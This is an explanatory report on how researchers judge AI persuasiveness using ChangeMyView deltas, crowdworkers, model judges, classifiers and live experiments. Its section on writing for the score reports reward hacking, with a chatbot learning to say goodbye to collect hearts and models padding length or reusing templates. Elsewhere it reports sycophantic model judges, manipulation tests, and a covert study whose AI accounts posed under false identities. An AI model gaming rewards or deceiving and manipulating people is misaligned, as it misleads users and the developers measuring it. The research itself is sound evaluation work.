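Evaluators use crowdworkers, language models or programs trained on past deltas to guess whether a new reply would have changed the poster's mind. The archive records which human replies earned deltas, so researchers can check how well each kind of judge guesses on those replies. Most do only slightly better than chance.

### Crowdworkers choosing between two replies

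Dönmez and Falenska used crowdworkers because they could not ask the original posters. For each of 100 posts, they showed three workers a reply that had won a delta and one written by GPT-3.5-turbo, in random order. The workers first said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply "more likely to change the opinion holder's view". The majority chose the AI reply for 83 of the 100 posts, a clear preference even with a margin of error of seven or eight points.

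The workers also agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, on a scale where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Careless clicking wouldn't give a figure that high. But alpha only measures agreement among the workers, not whether they agreed with the OP.

Raters who share a taste will agree on which reply is more persuasive, even if the poster's taste is different. Suppose a post argues that restaurants should abolish tipping. One reply explains in three tidy paragraphs why tips encourage good service. Another says, clumsily, that servers at a restaurant that dropped tips ended up taking home less. Three raters might all choose the tidy reply, for an alpha of 1, while the poster, a waiter who never mentioned the job, gives the delta to the clumsy one.

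The workers' taste seems to have differed from the posters'. In the same study, comments that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, the largest difference of any quality measured. The workers preferred the AI replies even though these had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than the delta winners. The workers also disagreed with each other most (alpha 0.62) when they compared an AI reply that expressed trust but conveyed no knowledge with a human reply that did convey knowledge, though that figure comes from only 25 posts.

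The workers' own opinions were closely linked to their guesses about the poster.

| Reply that the workers agreed with | Posts | Chose the delta winner | Chose the AI reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the delta winner | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the AI reply | 33 | 2 | 31 |

When workers agreed with only one of the replies, they picked it as the more persuasive 37 times out of 42. A person's own reaction is some evidence of how others will react, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a worker who already rejected the post's view could agree with a rebuttal without being persuaded, while the OP would have to give up part of their view.

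The workers' personal agreement with the replies can't explain the whole result, because they also chose the AI reply in 49 of the 58 comparisons where they agreed with both replies or neither.

Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that the workers "can only speculate" about what would persuade someone else. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) separates direct outcomes, such as a change in someone's belief, from proxy indicators, such as how effective a message seems. The 83% and the grades from OpenAI's raters are both proxy indicators.

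### Whether readers can find the delta winner

A simple way to check the raters is to show them two human replies, one of which won a delta, and ask which one won it. Hidey and McKeown (2018) did this with 200 threads in *Persuasive Influence Detection*. For each thread, three crowdworkers read the post and everything two challengers had written to the OP. They had to spend at least five minutes on each thread and justify each answer in at least 20 words.

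The majority picked the winner 54.84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked about each challenger separately, the majority correctly judged whether the OP would have found the argument convincing 57.14% of the time. On the same threads, a program trained on deltas scored 71.99% on the first task and 63.00% on the second.

The first human figure, 54.84%, is doubtful, however. Hidey and McKeown's results by topic imply that the majority was right in 127 of 184 threads, or 69%. Even if it was wrong in all the remaining threads, the total would be well above 54.84%. They don't explain the difference, so one of the figures is probably an error or counts something else. Careful strangers are therefore either barely better than chance at finding the winner or almost as good as the program, though even then they would miss about three winners in ten.

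If the workers had been guessing, their choices would have split about evenly instead of reaching 83%, so they must have been responding to a real difference between the AI replies and the human ones. But their choices are weak evidence that this difference would have mattered to the poster, because people often can't tell which of two human replies changed a poster's mind.

### Language models standing in for the poster

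Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on eight language models, using 3,016 matched pairs. They told each model that it was the original poster, showed it the post and one reply, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The models judged the two replies in each pair separately. The instructions were to award a delta only for a complete or "substantial" change. The forum accepts smaller changes, so a model could be marked wrong for rejecting a reply that had won a delta on a minor point.

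The researchers measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Half of the replies won a delta. If a model answers "yes" to a share q of them at random, it agrees with the posters on 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 of the replies, whatever q is. The formula then reduces to

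κ = 2p_o − 1

GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, misjudged 41.1% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. That gives a kappa of 1 − 2 × 0.411 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, the worst, misjudged 46.1% and had a kappa of 0.079.

The models were about equally inaccurate, but they made different kinds of mistake. Chen and colleagues call a model receptive if it mostly errs by accepting replies that failed, and resistant if it mostly errs by rejecting replies that won. These are the most extreme model of each kind and the one in the middle:

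| Model | Winning replies accepted | Losing replies accepted | All replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (receptive) | 84.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (neutral) | 56.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| GLM-4.7 (resistant) | 38.2% | 26.8% | 32.5% |

For the same set of replies, Gemini's estimated success rate is 80% and GLM's is 33%. MiniMax has the most balanced errors but is the least consistent, giving the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies.

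### Playing the poster or watching from outside

Chen and colleagues then changed only the models' role, telling each one that it was an impartial observer and asking it to predict whether the reply had changed the OP's view. All eight became more reluctant to say yes, and all became resistant. Gemini went from accepting about 80% of replies to accepting about 20%, and it contradicted its earlier answer on 59% of them. Its accuracy did not improve, with an error rate of 45.6% as the poster and 46.8% as the observer.

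The researchers suspect that a model playing the poster gives in because someone is arguing with it directly, and language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. People usually think persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Crowdworkers asked about a stranger may therefore expect too many changes of mind, while models asked the same question expect too few.

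An evaluator could avoid some of this trouble by checking only whether AI replies get more "yes" answers than human replies do. If a judge is too generous to everyone, the effect roughly cancels out. But a judge that rewards different qualities than posters do will still favor whichever side has more of the qualities it rewards.

Chen and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting one statistical model to the posters' decisions and another to the language models' decisions. The table gives the odds ratio for each feature, where 1 means no relationship.

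| Feature | Posters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply whose vocabulary differs more from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| More confident words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |
| More use of "we" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (no reliable link) | 0.90 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| More use of "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (no reliable link) | 1.16 |

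The second row is the most worrying for archival evaluations. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Carefully restating the poster's reasons before answering them could therefore raise a chatbot's score with a machine judge while making the real poster less likely to give a delta.

The models also seemed to undervalue emotional appeals. Replies that relied on these alone won a delta 41.7% of the time, but the models accepted only 24.3% of them on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the gap could easily be smaller in a larger sample. The models performed about the same on replies to claims of fact, value judgments and calls for a policy.

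A panel of models is unlikely to fix these problems. Any two of the eight models agreed with each other (kappa between 0.190 and 0.548) more than any of them agreed with the posters. Averaging their answers would remove mistakes that only one model makes, but the models share many of their mistakes.

A panel of models can work well when it predicts something other than the poster's reaction. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested models on an online debate dataset that records how people voted. The models were about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and a combination of models was better than people. But the voters were onlookers, while the evidence from ChangeMyView concerns the person whose view is being challenged.

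Models also do poorly when asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. Freeborn and colleagues cut each discussion off at a random point and had two Llama models rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the poster was to change their mind. They converted the ratings to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (lower is better). The larger model scored 0.312. Adjusting its forecasts with a small amount of data improved this to 0.238, still about 3% worse than always forecasting the average success rate. Part of the difficulty is that the model saw only part of each conversation, and the delta may have depended on the rest.

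### Programs trained on deltas

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. Researchers train one on thousands of human replies, each labeled by whether it won a delta, and it finds patterns that separate the two groups. It can then score any text, including a chatbot's.

Hidey and McKeown trained a neural network on 19,516 exchanges, of which 4,667 had ended in a delta. The network used the order of sentences and the connections between them, such as cause or contrast. On the held-out matched pairs, it picked the winner from the root replies 69.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for a model using the word-overlap features from 2016. It also beat the roughly 65% that researchers reported in 2026, so any ceiling on the task is probably at least a few points above that.

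When judging single replies, the network was right 77.2% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 74.5% of the time, because 1,836 of the 2,465 test exchanges had failed. The network's AUC of 0.795 is more informative, since random guessing would score 0.5 however many exchanges had failed.

Another approach, used in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), is to have a language model rate arguments from the forum on qualities such as how interesting and shareable they are. A random forest, a simpler program that combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses the ratings to predict whether an argument will succeed. It is easier to see which qualities the random forest relies on than to interpret the patterns inside a neural network.

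Some of the patterns Hidey and McKeown found in their network are not patterns of good argument. The words it weighted most heavily included "objectified" and "linguist", which the researchers think may just mark subjects on which people hold strong opinions. The network performed worst relative to the crowdworkers on government and science, where judging a reply often requires knowing facts. A program with this weakness could score a chatbot's reply as highly for an invented statistic as for a real one.

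AI replies may also differ from anything in the classifier's training data. Dönmez and Falenska scored comments for nine social qualities, such as trust, support and knowledge. Most human comments showed one quality, about 23% showed none and about 2% showed four. Every AI reply showed at least one, and some showed six. If a classifier is trained on human comments, its training data includes very few replies that flatter, sympathize, inform and disagree all at once, so its scores for such replies are mostly extrapolated from simpler comments.

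Even familiar features can mean something different in AI text. A person who adds three links to a reply has probably spent time looking for sources and may know the subject well. Links correlate with success partly because knowledgeable people include them. A chatbot can add links and bullet points to a strong argument or an empty one with equal ease, so these features are weaker evidence of quality in its replies. An evaluator can detect unfamiliar AI replies by counting how many human replies resemble each one, but the count doesn't show whether a familiar feature means the same thing as it does in human replies.

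### What happens when a model writes for the score

These errors get worse when someone uses the classifier to improve the replies it will later judge. The simplest way to do this is to generate many replies and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of the reply's real persuasiveness and an unrelated error, and both vary by the same amount. The best-scoring reply out of 100 will, on average, score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but half of that lead will be error. Picking the highest score favors replies the classifier overrates as well as persuasive ones.

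A developer could go further and use reinforcement learning to train the model to raise the classifier's score. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including what researchers call reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the classifier that no ordinary reply would have exposed.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a close parallel to training on deltas, a chatbot trained to write messages that would get a heart reaction, which users also choose to give. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users tend to react as they leave. The chatbot learned to end conversations, though that wasn't what users were thanking it for. In the most strongly trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn. It also asked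 about half as many follow-up questions.

Deltas have similar weak points. One is length, since the longer reply wins 59% of matched pairs, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes language models that learned to raise their rewards by writing longer answers. A classifier trained on whole exchanges might also learn to recognize the friendly tone of a conversation in which the poster has already begun to change their mind. A model could copy that tone in its first message without persuading anyone.

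Other teams have run into these problems while training models to persuade. *ToMAP* (2025) rewarded a model for changing an opponent's position, found that it repeated its earlier points instead of making new ones, and added a penalty for repetition. In *RebuttalAgent* (2026), a model that answers academic reviewers used repetitive templates that earned high scores, until the researchers added a reward for variety. Both teams could fix the flaw because it was easy to see. Neither team used deltas as the reward, but a classifier trained on deltas could be exploited in the same way, and its flaws might be harder to spot.

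This problem can also affect crowdworkers. Developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters like before evaluators test them for persuasion. The survey of reward models cites evidence that this training can make raters accept wrong answers more often. GPT-3.5-turbo's 83% may therefore be partly a result of training it to please raters.

### How rare deltas swamp a weak judge

At the forum's real rate of deltas, a weak judge's picks are nearly all losers, as the figures for GPT-5.4 mini showed, and a better judge hardly helps. One that accepted 60% of winning replies and 40% of losing ones would be slightly better than GPT-5.5 was in the test by Chen and colleagues. Out of 10,000 replies with 100 winners, it would accept 60 winners and 3,960 losers, so the share of its picks that won would be

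60 / (60 + 3,960) ≈ 1.5%

For half of its picks to be right, the judge would have to accept only about 0.6% of the losing replies instead of 40%.

The same numbers make it hard to compare two chatbots by how many of their replies the judge accepts. If a share t of a chatbot's replies would really earn a delta, the judge accepts

0.6t + 0.4(1 − t) = 0.4 + 0.2t

A chatbot that would persuade 1% of posters scores 40.2%, and one that would persuade 5% scores 41.0%. This difference is so small that an evaluator would need about 30,000 replies from each chatbot to be reasonably sure it wasn't due to chance.

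More replies wouldn't help if the judge treats AI text differently. Suppose it accepts 45% of losing replies, rather than 40%, when they are as polished as a chatbot's. The chatbot's score would rise by about five points, more than six times the gap between the two chatbots above, even though it persuaded no more people. Nobody can measure that 45% from the archive because it contains no AI replies known to have failed.

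### Nine tests, seven winners

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) gives reason to think that the choice of judge matters even when an evaluator only wants to know which model is the most persuasive. The researchers ran nine published automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played the person being persuaded wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in the three tests that scored results with a language model.

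Seven models came first in at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 means two tests ranked the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

Eight of the nine tests were individually consistent. Splitting their items in half at random gave similar rankings, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. As with the crowdworkers, a test can be reliable without measuring what the evaluator intended.

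The eight reliable tests require quite different things. Dementaviciute and colleagues also compared each ranking with a measure of general ability that combines a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

| What the model has to do | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one of two arguments | 0.65 |
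| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Trick another model into saying a codeword (MakeMeSay) | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Con another model out of money (MakeMePay) | −0.04 |
| Convince another model of a false claim | −0.57 |

Part of the disagreement came from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 declined every game of MakeMeSay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero because it persuades nobody. Excluding refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

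Some refusals were harder to spot. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Among the paragraphs that supported the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on that test mostly meant that the model wouldn't lie, which is reassuring, but the score is weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be without its safeguards.

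Scores on tests of honest persuasion correlated moderately with one another, while scores on tests of manipulation correlated with almost nothing. This pattern could be a coincidence, since only eight tests were reliable, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the eighteen groupings they tried. Still, a ChangeMyView test would plausibly behave like the honest persuasion tests, because it asks a model to rebut an opinion openly. If so, models would rarely refuse, their ranking would partly follow general ability, and a high percentile would tell a developer little about a model's skill at fraud. So when OpenAI replaced its ChangeMyView test with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay in the GPT-4.5 card, it changed what it was measuring as well as how.

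The models' rankings also depended on whom they were trying to persuade. The test about eating less meat used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard. The rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30, so the models that did best with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. If real posters differ in the same way, the choice of archived posts could change which model looks most persuasive.

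In one of these tests, GPT-4o made 211 comparisons of written justifications and chose the same one as human judges 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, far above the 0.178 that GPT-5.5 reached with ChangeMyView posters. The tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause. But the human judges in the first test were onlookers choosing the more persuasive text, and a language model seems to be much better at predicting their choices than at predicting what will change the mind of someone defending their own opinion.

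The tests disagreed most about the most advanced models, where developers most need an answer. Among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, the correlation between tests averaged 0.35, largely because most tests put the weakest models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, it averaged 0.00. Five models is a small sample, but if that result holds up, a developer could make any of several leading models look the most or least persuasive by choosing the test.

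## Why no live person is persuaded, and what live tests measure instead

Crowdworkers, language models and classifiers all have to guess, because the poster never saw the AI reply. Some notation makes the gap precise. Let Y(i, r) be 1 if poster i would award a delta after reading reply r, and 0 if they wouldn't. For each post, an evaluator has a human reply h and an AI reply a, and wants the average of

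Y(i, a) − Y(i, h)

The archive records Y(i, h), whether the original poster gave the human reply a delta. It has no record of Y(i, a), the same outcome for the AI reply, because the poster never saw that reply.

Every experiment has missing outcomes. A patient in a drug trial takes either the drug or the placebo, so the researchers never learn how that patient would have done on the other one. Instead, they assign patients at random and compare the two groups' averages. An archival evaluation can't do this because it has no group that reads the AI reply.

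If human replies win a delta 3% of the time, the archived deltas are consistent with AI replies persuading anywhere from 0% to 100% of posters, so the AI's advantage over humans could be anywhere from −3 to +97 percentage points. Collecting more threads wouldn't narrow this range; that requires an assumption about what the ratings mean.

### What a rating has to get right

A rating can replace Y only if raters order replies as posters would, for AI text as well as human text. It is simplest to require that a score mean the same thing whoever wrote the reply. If R is the score, then for every value s

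P(Y = 1 | R = s, AI reply) = P(Y = 1 | R = s, human reply)

Evaluators can estimate the right side from the archive, but the left side contains the missing outcome.

Suppose raters call every reply strong or weak. Strong human replies win a delta 4% of the time and weak ones 1%, so the raters can order human text. They call 30% of human replies strong, and 80% of AI replies. The human success rate is

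0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

If the labels mean the same thing for AI text, the AI success rate is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

But perhaps raters call many AI replies strong because they are courteous and well organized, and those replies succeed only 1.5% of the time. The AI success rate would then be 1.4%, lower than the human rate. The archive and the ratings would be the same in both cases.

There is only weak evidence that raters agree with posters about human-written text. Crowdworkers may do little better than chance at picking the reply that won a delta, and the best model that Chen and colleagues tested reached a kappa of only 0.178.

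Research on advertising is a little more encouraging. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes a dispute about whether ratings track real persuasion. People who find a message persuasive may change more than people who don't, but that doesn't necessarily mean the messages with the highest average ratings change the most minds, and an evaluator needs to know which messages do. In a study by Ma and colleagues, vaping-prevention ads that participants rated as more persuasive did leave them less susceptible to vaping much later. But those raters were the audience for the ads, whereas an archival rater has to judge what would persuade someone else.

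Ratings of a message's effectiveness may also overstate its success. For this reason, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled seven studies, used the outcome closest to a real change of belief or behavior in each one. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in which tailoring messages to people's personalities had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive the messages seemed.

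Only live people can provide evidence of how persuasive AI text is. In 2024, Anthropic tried replacing the participants in a persuasion study with language models, but the models' scores didn't correlate well with people's. The company suspected that the models favored their own writing or were too easily persuaded. Noels and colleagues cite another case, in which simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behavior, but real participants showed no significant change.

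A judge can learn to rank AI text by persuasiveness if it is trained on data about how such text changes people's beliefs, which the archive can't provide. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 UK adults talk with language models and rate their agreement with a political statement before and after. They trained a program on 56,283 of these conversations to predict changes of belief, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, but added only about 0.6 points for the most advanced commercial models.

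### Real deltas in the Zurich experiment

University of Zurich researchers observed Y(i, a) directly by posting AI replies on ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalized version, they also received the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the OP's last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned version used GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

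The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

| Version | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
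| Human root replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The percentiles compare each version's success rate with those of individual people. Regular commenters had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. OpenAI's percentile compares single replies instead of people, so a model could win 80% of those comparisons and still earn deltas more often than nearly every regular user.

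If the researchers counted people's follow-up messages as well as their root replies, the percentiles would overstate the AI's performance, because it wrote almost no follow-ups. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads in the data that the moderators later released.

The 2.7% baseline is fairer because it includes only root replies and credits them with any delta in the conversation that followed. In one thread about paying some teachers more than others, the OP rejected a root reply that called teaching a public good, then gave a delta to a later message in the same exchange, so the baseline counts the root reply as a success. But the baseline also includes hurried replies and clarifying questions, while every AI reply had been chosen over 15 others.

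Speed could also have helped the AI, since early replies earn deltas more often. The system waited a random time before posting, between ten minutes and three hours and usually about 15 minutes. The AI's advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the time between the post and the reply, but they don't report the adjusted rates.

The analysis also excludes posts that were later deleted, which leaves 478 of the 1,061 the AI replied to. If the three versions had about equal numbers of posts, those 478 produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the AI would have succeeded on 6.6% of the 1,061 posts, about 2.4 times the human rate. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give 7.7%. The AI's lead over ordinary commenters therefore looks real, but it may be closer to threefold than sixfold.

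The community-aligned result casts doubt on archived deltas as a guide to persuasion. Extra training on winning comments produced replies that won about half as often as the generic ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, since the generic version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o. But in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training models to imitate conversations chosen from the 9,000 most persuasive earlier ones also produced no significant gain. What makes an argument succeed may be hard to copy from its text.

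Forum members objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent, using accounts that hid their automation and claimed false identities.

The false identities also affect what the experiment measured. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the comments, and it found that 43% made first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or a personal trauma. Some posters may have been persuaded by invented experiences. Forum members also asked how the researchers could know that the posters were human. If some were bots, their deltas weren't live outcomes either.

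### Asking people before and after

Researchers can measure whether live readers are persuaded, with their consent, by recruiting people for a survey. In an early example, Anthropic's 2024 study, participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. Anthropic tested 56 claims on subjects it chose because few people had fixed opinions on them, such as the regulation of AI companions. For comparison, three people competing for a bonus each wrote an argument for a given claim.

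Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, was about as persuasive as the human writers. Most participants kept the same rating or changed it by one point. Anthropic also had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, to check how much ratings drift for other reasons, and those ratings barely changed. The company warned that some participants might have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. Someone giving a delta on ChangeMyView may feel a similar pressure, but nobody pays them to take part.

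The 2025 experiments tested conversations instead of single arguments, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. AISI cautions in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary for general readers, that it's unclear how far people would have such conversations outside a survey. This is less of a concern for the Zurich experiment, because its posters had come to the forum to argue.

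Neither Anthropic nor the 2025 team compared the models with expert persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison across 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something nonpolitical.

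| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours before their first attempt, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI and a chance to see what it would have written in their place.

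The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was held to their length and speed. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion across the human and AI conditions.

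This result is directly relevant to archival evaluations, although the AI's speed matters less there because forum commenters don't write under time pressure. The length of its replies still matters, and an evaluator who allows a model several hundred words may mostly be measuring its tendency to write that much.

Surveys can also record what people do. In a separate experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both participants' attitudes and whether they wanted to sign a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated.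 A delta records neither an action nor a change on an attitude scale, so it can't show which of the two an AI reply would have produced.

### What the missing poster would have added

In a live conversation, a poster who isn't persuaded can explain why, and the AI can answer. Some participants in the 2025 experiments read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so archival evaluations test models in their weaker format. But evaluations that keep only root replies also discard human challengers' follow-ups, and it's unclear whether models or humans lose more. The Zurich experiment doesn't help answer this, since its accounts rarely wrote a second message.

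An archived post at least includes the poster's reasons, but these seem to help a model only a little. In one part of the 2025 experiments, the researchers gave the model each participant's starting score and written explanation of their view. This and the other forms of personalization they tried each added less than a point. In the Zurich results, personalized replies also did hardly better than generic ones.

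The reasons a poster leaves out may matter more. A man who argues on the forum that cities should ban cars might not mention that a driver once hit his brother. A rater without that memory may find a reply about delivery vans convincing even if it would not persuade him. In a conversation, the poster might bring up the accident, and the AI would have to respond to it.

Posters may also wonder whether they are talking with an AI. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which labeling arguments as AI-generated made them less persuasive, while the 2026 team cites one that found no such effect. Neither the Zurich posters nor the participants in the 2026 experiments knew whether they were talking with a machine, so those results may not apply to text that people recognize as AI-generated. Suspicion could also grow over time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans,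 and Why* (2025), the AI became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while the human persuaders held steady. A rater who reads one archived exchange can't reproduce that decline.

A rating also cannot show whether a change of mind would last. One month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The Zurich deltas, like archived ones, cannot show whether a change lasted, because they record what posters thought while a thread was active.

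### Whether archival and live tests agree

Archival and live tests haven't yet covered enough of the same models to show whether they rank them alike. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* puts GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the same range on the archival test, but it also reports that raters who compared short political messages side by side preferred GPT-4o's to o3-mini's.

The 2025 experiments ranked four commercial models by how much they shifted people's views: the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.8 points), GPT-4.5 (10.5), Grok-3 (9.1) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6). OpenAI didn't publish a ChangeMyView score for GPT-4.5 or for Grok-3, which another company makes. That leaves GPT-4o, whose two versions ranked first and last, 3.2 points apart. An archival score labeled only "GPT-4o" could belong to either version.

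The results are more consistent on whether AI replies are more persuasive than ordinary human ones. OpenAI's raters, the Zurich posters and the participants in the 2026 experiments all favored the AI. Agreement across three such different methods is a reason to trust the direction of the archival result, though not its size.

Two earlier results are harder to reconcile. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5-turbo to delta winners in 83% of comparisons in Dönmez and Falenska's study, while Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger model, only matched paid writers in Anthropic's live test. Both results could be right. Raters who share a taste will choose a slightly better reply almost every time, so an 83% preference doesn't show how much better the reply is. A before-and-after test like Anthropic's measures how far people's opinions move, and a slight advantage could easily go undetected when most people move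 by one point or not at all.

The remaining differences between the tests are hard to remove after the fact.

| Test | Whose view might change | Measure of success | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's archival test | Nobody's | A rater's grade from 1 to 5 | Persuasive forum replies |
| Zurich experiment | Posters defending their own opinions | A delta | All root replies |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Survey participants given a claim | Change on a 1–7 scale | Writers competing for a bonus |
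| 2025 experiments | Survey participants given an issue | Change on a 0–100 scale | None |
| 2026 experiments | Survey participants given an issue or a charity | Change on a 0–100 scale, or a donation | The public, debaters and canvassers |

The human baseline in live tests can also vary a great deal. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI conversations that could last more than eight minutes with 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates. A chatbot that is more persuasive than a short video may not be more persuasive than a good forum comment.

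The audience matters too, because survey participants may have no strong opinion on their assigned issue, and some already agree with the AI's side. The closest match to a ChangeMyView poster is a participant who starts out opposed. Among such participants in the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with people. These figures are far higher than the Zurich delta rates, but that doesn't mean surveys exaggerate persuasion, because a participant can cross the midpoint of a scale without announcing it, and a poster can give a delta for a small point while keeping the view.

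*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to combining the two measures. After talking with a model, its participants said whether the conversation had changed their views and explained their answer in their own words, which is close to awarding a delta. A similar study could recruit people who already hold the opinions in a set of archived posts, show each person an AI or a human reply, and have outsiders grade the same replies. It would measure Y(i, a) for people who had agreed to take part, and show whether outsiders' grades predict persuasion as well for AI replies as for human ones.

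## What the archive spares people and what it still asks of them

An archival evaluation doesn't try to change anyone's view, whereas survey experiments try to change the views of people who have agreed to take part, and the Zurich experiment did the same to people who hadn't. Nobody on the forum mistakes a machine for a person, and discussions there carry on as before. These are large advantages for a developer who tests a new model every few months, since covert live tests on that schedule could flood the forum with AI comments.

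### The moderators' comparison

ChangeMyView's moderators made a similar case in April 2025, when they told members about the Zurich experiment. In a statement that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces in full, they wrote that the researchers had no need to experiment on people without their consent. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently done similar research with "a downloaded copy" of the forum's data, and argued that if OpenAI could create "a more ethical research design", the Zurich team should have done so too.

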